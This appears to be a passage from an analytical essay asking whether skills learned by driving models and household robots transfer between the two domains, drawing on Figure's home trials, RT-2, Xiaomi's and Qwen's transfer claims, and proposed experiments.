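Another company, Figure, published results in September 2026 for a humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot made beds, folded towels and tidied living rooms, and a trial counted as a success only if it finished the whole task. It succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version that had the same training in the chores but no pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behavior.

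This is close to the experiment that driving lacks, a comparison of matched networks with and without pretraining. The gain is large, but the test used familiar chores in new homes. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the figures come from the company and have not been peer reviewed. They are still better evidence than a video, because a demonstration may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

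In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine told Patel that his median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years, or 2030. The success rates reported so far are well short of what that would require. A robot that gets each of 20 daily chores right 80 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of a day without a failure. At 99 percent per chore, the chance is 82 percent. Households may tolerate some failures, though, which gives home robots an advantage over taxis.

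### From cars to other robots and back

Much of the exchange of methods so far has gone from robots to cars. The first vision-language-action model was Google's RT-2, which controlled a robot arm in July 2023, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. On request, it moved a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. Nvidia's driving models follow the same basic design. The 2025 survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* says that methods now move in both directions and calls a car "essentially a robot that drives". The shared design does not show that a skill learned in one machine helps another.

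Xiaomi claims to have found such a benefit. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) describes one model for driving and household robots that set records on 17 robotics benchmarks and did well on 12 for driving, and reports "strong positive transfer" between the two fields. But the robotics benchmarks cover planning, spatial understanding and judging how an object can be used. A model can do well on all of these without moving an arm, so they don't test grip. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar claim for a model that generates videos of both robot arms and driving. Its evidence for transfer across such different settings is a selection of example frames, and generating a video is not the same as controlling a machine.

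No published experiment seems to show whether driving data helps a robot handle objects. Tesla could test this with its Optimus robot by training two copies of the robot's network, one with added driving recordings and the other with an equal amount of unrelated video. Its engineers would then count how many hours of demonstrations each copy needed to reach the same success rate in unfamiliar kitchens.

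### What success and failure in one domain can show

Success within a limited domain is weak evidence of general competence, because a system with only narrow skills would succeed there too. In 2025, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, according to Market Business News. It worked behind safety barriers on a fixed task. A year later, a Figure robot failed 44 percent of its trials in ordinary homes, which someone who had seen only the factory would probably not have guessed. Waymo's maps, operating limits and remote staff also make its task easier, so its record shows that the whole arrangement works but not that the software would manage elsewhere.

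Critics who infer from a robotaxi's rare failures that it has no physical understanding are also mistaken, because they are applying a standard that a skilled cook would fail. Suppose a household robot mishandles one object in 10,000. If it handles 500 a day, it has an accident about every three weeks, and most owners would call it skillful. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and makes one bad mistake every 10,000 miles makes 400 a week, and regulators would take it off the road.

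A low failure rate doesn't show that a car can handle new situations, because a car that mishandles every new scene can have the same rate as one with only random lapses. The relevant measure is how much worse a system does on new cases than on familiar ones of similar difficulty. Tests of π0.7 allow a rough comparison for housework, where failure rates were often under 10 percent on familiar tasks and between 20 and 40 percent on new ones. Robotaxi companies have published far more data, covering many miles of driving, but not separate failure rates for familiar and new situations.

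Several observations would help to separate general skill from skill that belongs to one domain.

| Observation | If the skill is general | If it is specific |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in new scenes, compared with familiar ones | Somewhat more common | Many times more common |
| The same system without its maps or remote staff | Slower, with few extra mistakes | Many more mistakes |
| Data needed for each new job or city | Falls steadily | Stays about the same |
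| Driving recordings added to a robot's training | Fewer demonstrations needed | No change |

Physical Intelligence may soon have data for the third row. In October it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that other companies can adapt its models by uploading recordings of their own robots. It could report how much data each customer needed to reach a given success rate, and whether later customers in unrelated industries needed less than earlier ones.

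The last row bears most directly on whether driving is a fair test, but a negative result would need careful interpretation. Driving recordings contain almost no information about grip, so they might not help a robot open a jar even if it learned a good deal from them about moving through a crowded room. Engineers would have to test the two abilities separately. If the recordings didn't help a robot get down a busy hospital corridor without bumping into anyone, that would be much stronger evidence that skills learned from driving don't transfer to other physical tasks.
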